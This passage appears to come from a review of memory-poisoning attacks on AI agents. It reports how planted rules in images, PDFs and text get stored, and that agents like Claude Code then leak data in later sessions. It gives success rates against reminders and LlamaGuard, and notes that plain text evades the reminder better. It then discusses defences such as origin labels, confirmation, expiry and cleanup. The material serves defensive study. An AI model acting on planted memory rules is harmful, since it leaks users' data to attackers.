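The reminder nearly eliminated memory writes from images and PDFs, but most writes from plain text remained. This fits the earlier suggestion that agents are more cautious with files they have to parse first. An instruction to distrust outside sources helps only if the agent can identify outside content.

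An attacker's obvious response is to publish a text file instead of a picture. The reminder also describes the exact behavior that the attack relies on, so it may work less well against a planted fact, such as a false description of a meal, than against a planted rule. Answers to the ordinary questions stayed about as accurate as before, but Huang and colleagues didn't test whether the agent still saved the user's real preferences.

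### Checks before the agent acts

The second part of the reminder told the agent to ask the user before acting on a stored rule in a way that might disclose information, but it had almost no effect. Once the rule was in memory, Claude Code leaked data in 96.7% of trials with or without the reminder, and OpenClaw leaked data in 97.8% without it and 96.7% with it. According to the saved rule, the user wants the extra guest invited, so the agent may treat permission as already given.

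The chance that one exposure leads to a leak in one later session is the write rate multiplied by the activation rate. For an image and Claude Code, it falls from 63.4% to 2.1%, entirely because there are fewer writes. For plain text, it falls only from 93.5% to 81.6%.

*MemVenom* reports a similar weakness in two ready-made safeguards: a set of fixed safety rules and LlamaGuard, a classifier that labels text as safe or unsafe. The tests seem to have used the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL and the decoy-page goal, since the undefended rates match those for that setting.

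| Safeguard | SeeAct | ReAct-style agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.97% | 80.15% |
| Fixed rules | 77.65% | 75.97% |
| LlamaGuard | 75.89% | 50.71% |

LlamaGuard stopped more than a third of the successful attacks on the ReAct-style agent but only about a fifth on SeeAct. Opening a web page is ordinary for a web agent, so a classifier that looks for dangerous content has little to flag. A bank transfer might be easier to detect, but the paper reports only one set of results.

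It is also unknown how often these safeguards blocked harmless tasks. The paper lists a rate labeled "RR" for each one, but in all four cases it exactly equals the drop in attack success, so it adds no information.

### Proposals: labels, confirmation and expiry

*MemVenom* recommends several stronger measures without testing them, among them tracking where each memory came from and checking recalled memories against the user's task before the agent acts. A record of origin would supply what the agents in the reminder test lacked. Each memory would carry a label such as "typed by the user", "from a document" or "from a web page", and anything that the agent derives from it would inherit the least trusted label:

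$$\mathrm{trust}(m)=\min_{p\,\in\,\mathrm{sources}(m)}\mathrm{trust}(p)$$

A calendar rule copied from a PDF would keep the label "from a document" even if the agent rephrased it, and the software could require approval before acting on the rule. The label has to be stored outside the memory's text, or the attacker could write it. Origin labels would be less effective against LUCID. The user shared the pasta photograph, so its label would be "from the user" even though someone else altered the pixels on the way.

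User confirmation is only partly tested, because the reminder told the model to ask for it but the model still decided whether to do so. Software could instead block every memory write until the user approves it on screen. This would also work for plain text if users read what they approve. For pictures, the request could show the photograph next to the sentence the agent is trying to save. A user who took a picture of pasta would probably notice the words "a bowl of fresh fruit". Frequent requests would soon lead people to approve without looking, which is a reason to limit them to memories that can trigger payments, messages or file sharing.

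An expiry date limits the harm from a memory that passes every other check. At the rates in the earlier estimate, a rule that Claude Code might copy from an image causes 3.9 harmful actions on average over ten matching sessions. If rules lapsed after three matching sessions unless the user renewed them, the average would be 1.2, but the user's genuine preferences would lapse too. In the supplier case from *MemSecBench*, the PDF gave an end date and the agent dropped it. A separate date field that the software checks would have blocked the July payment.

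### Cleaning a store after an attack

Deleting the planted picture may not be enough, because its caption, the facts the agent extracted, a summary that mentions them and the agent's replies can all repeat the false content. The expense summary in *MemHarmBench* that kept the wrong company's name is an example.

A full cleanup would start from the planted item and follow the origin records to everything derived from it. Without such records, the owner has two cruder options. Restoring a copy of the memory from before the first write removes every trace of the item, but also everything the agent has learned since. Rebuilding the memory from the original conversations without the item keeps more, but works only if the system stored those conversations. Neither option reverses actions the agent has already taken, such as sending invitations.

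An owner who knows only that something is wrong could caption a blurred copy of every stored image with a different model, then list the entries whose old and new captions disagree. This might expose noise that fooled the first model, but it would miss an edited photograph, since both models would describe the same false scene or omit the same small detail.

A retrieval corpus is easier to clean than an agent's memory because it usually holds fewer derived records. The owner deletes the poisoned item, its caption and its embedding. But if a duplicate filter had kept the planted photograph and dropped the genuine one, deleting the planted one would leave the museum with no picture of the door, and the owner would have to find the original again.
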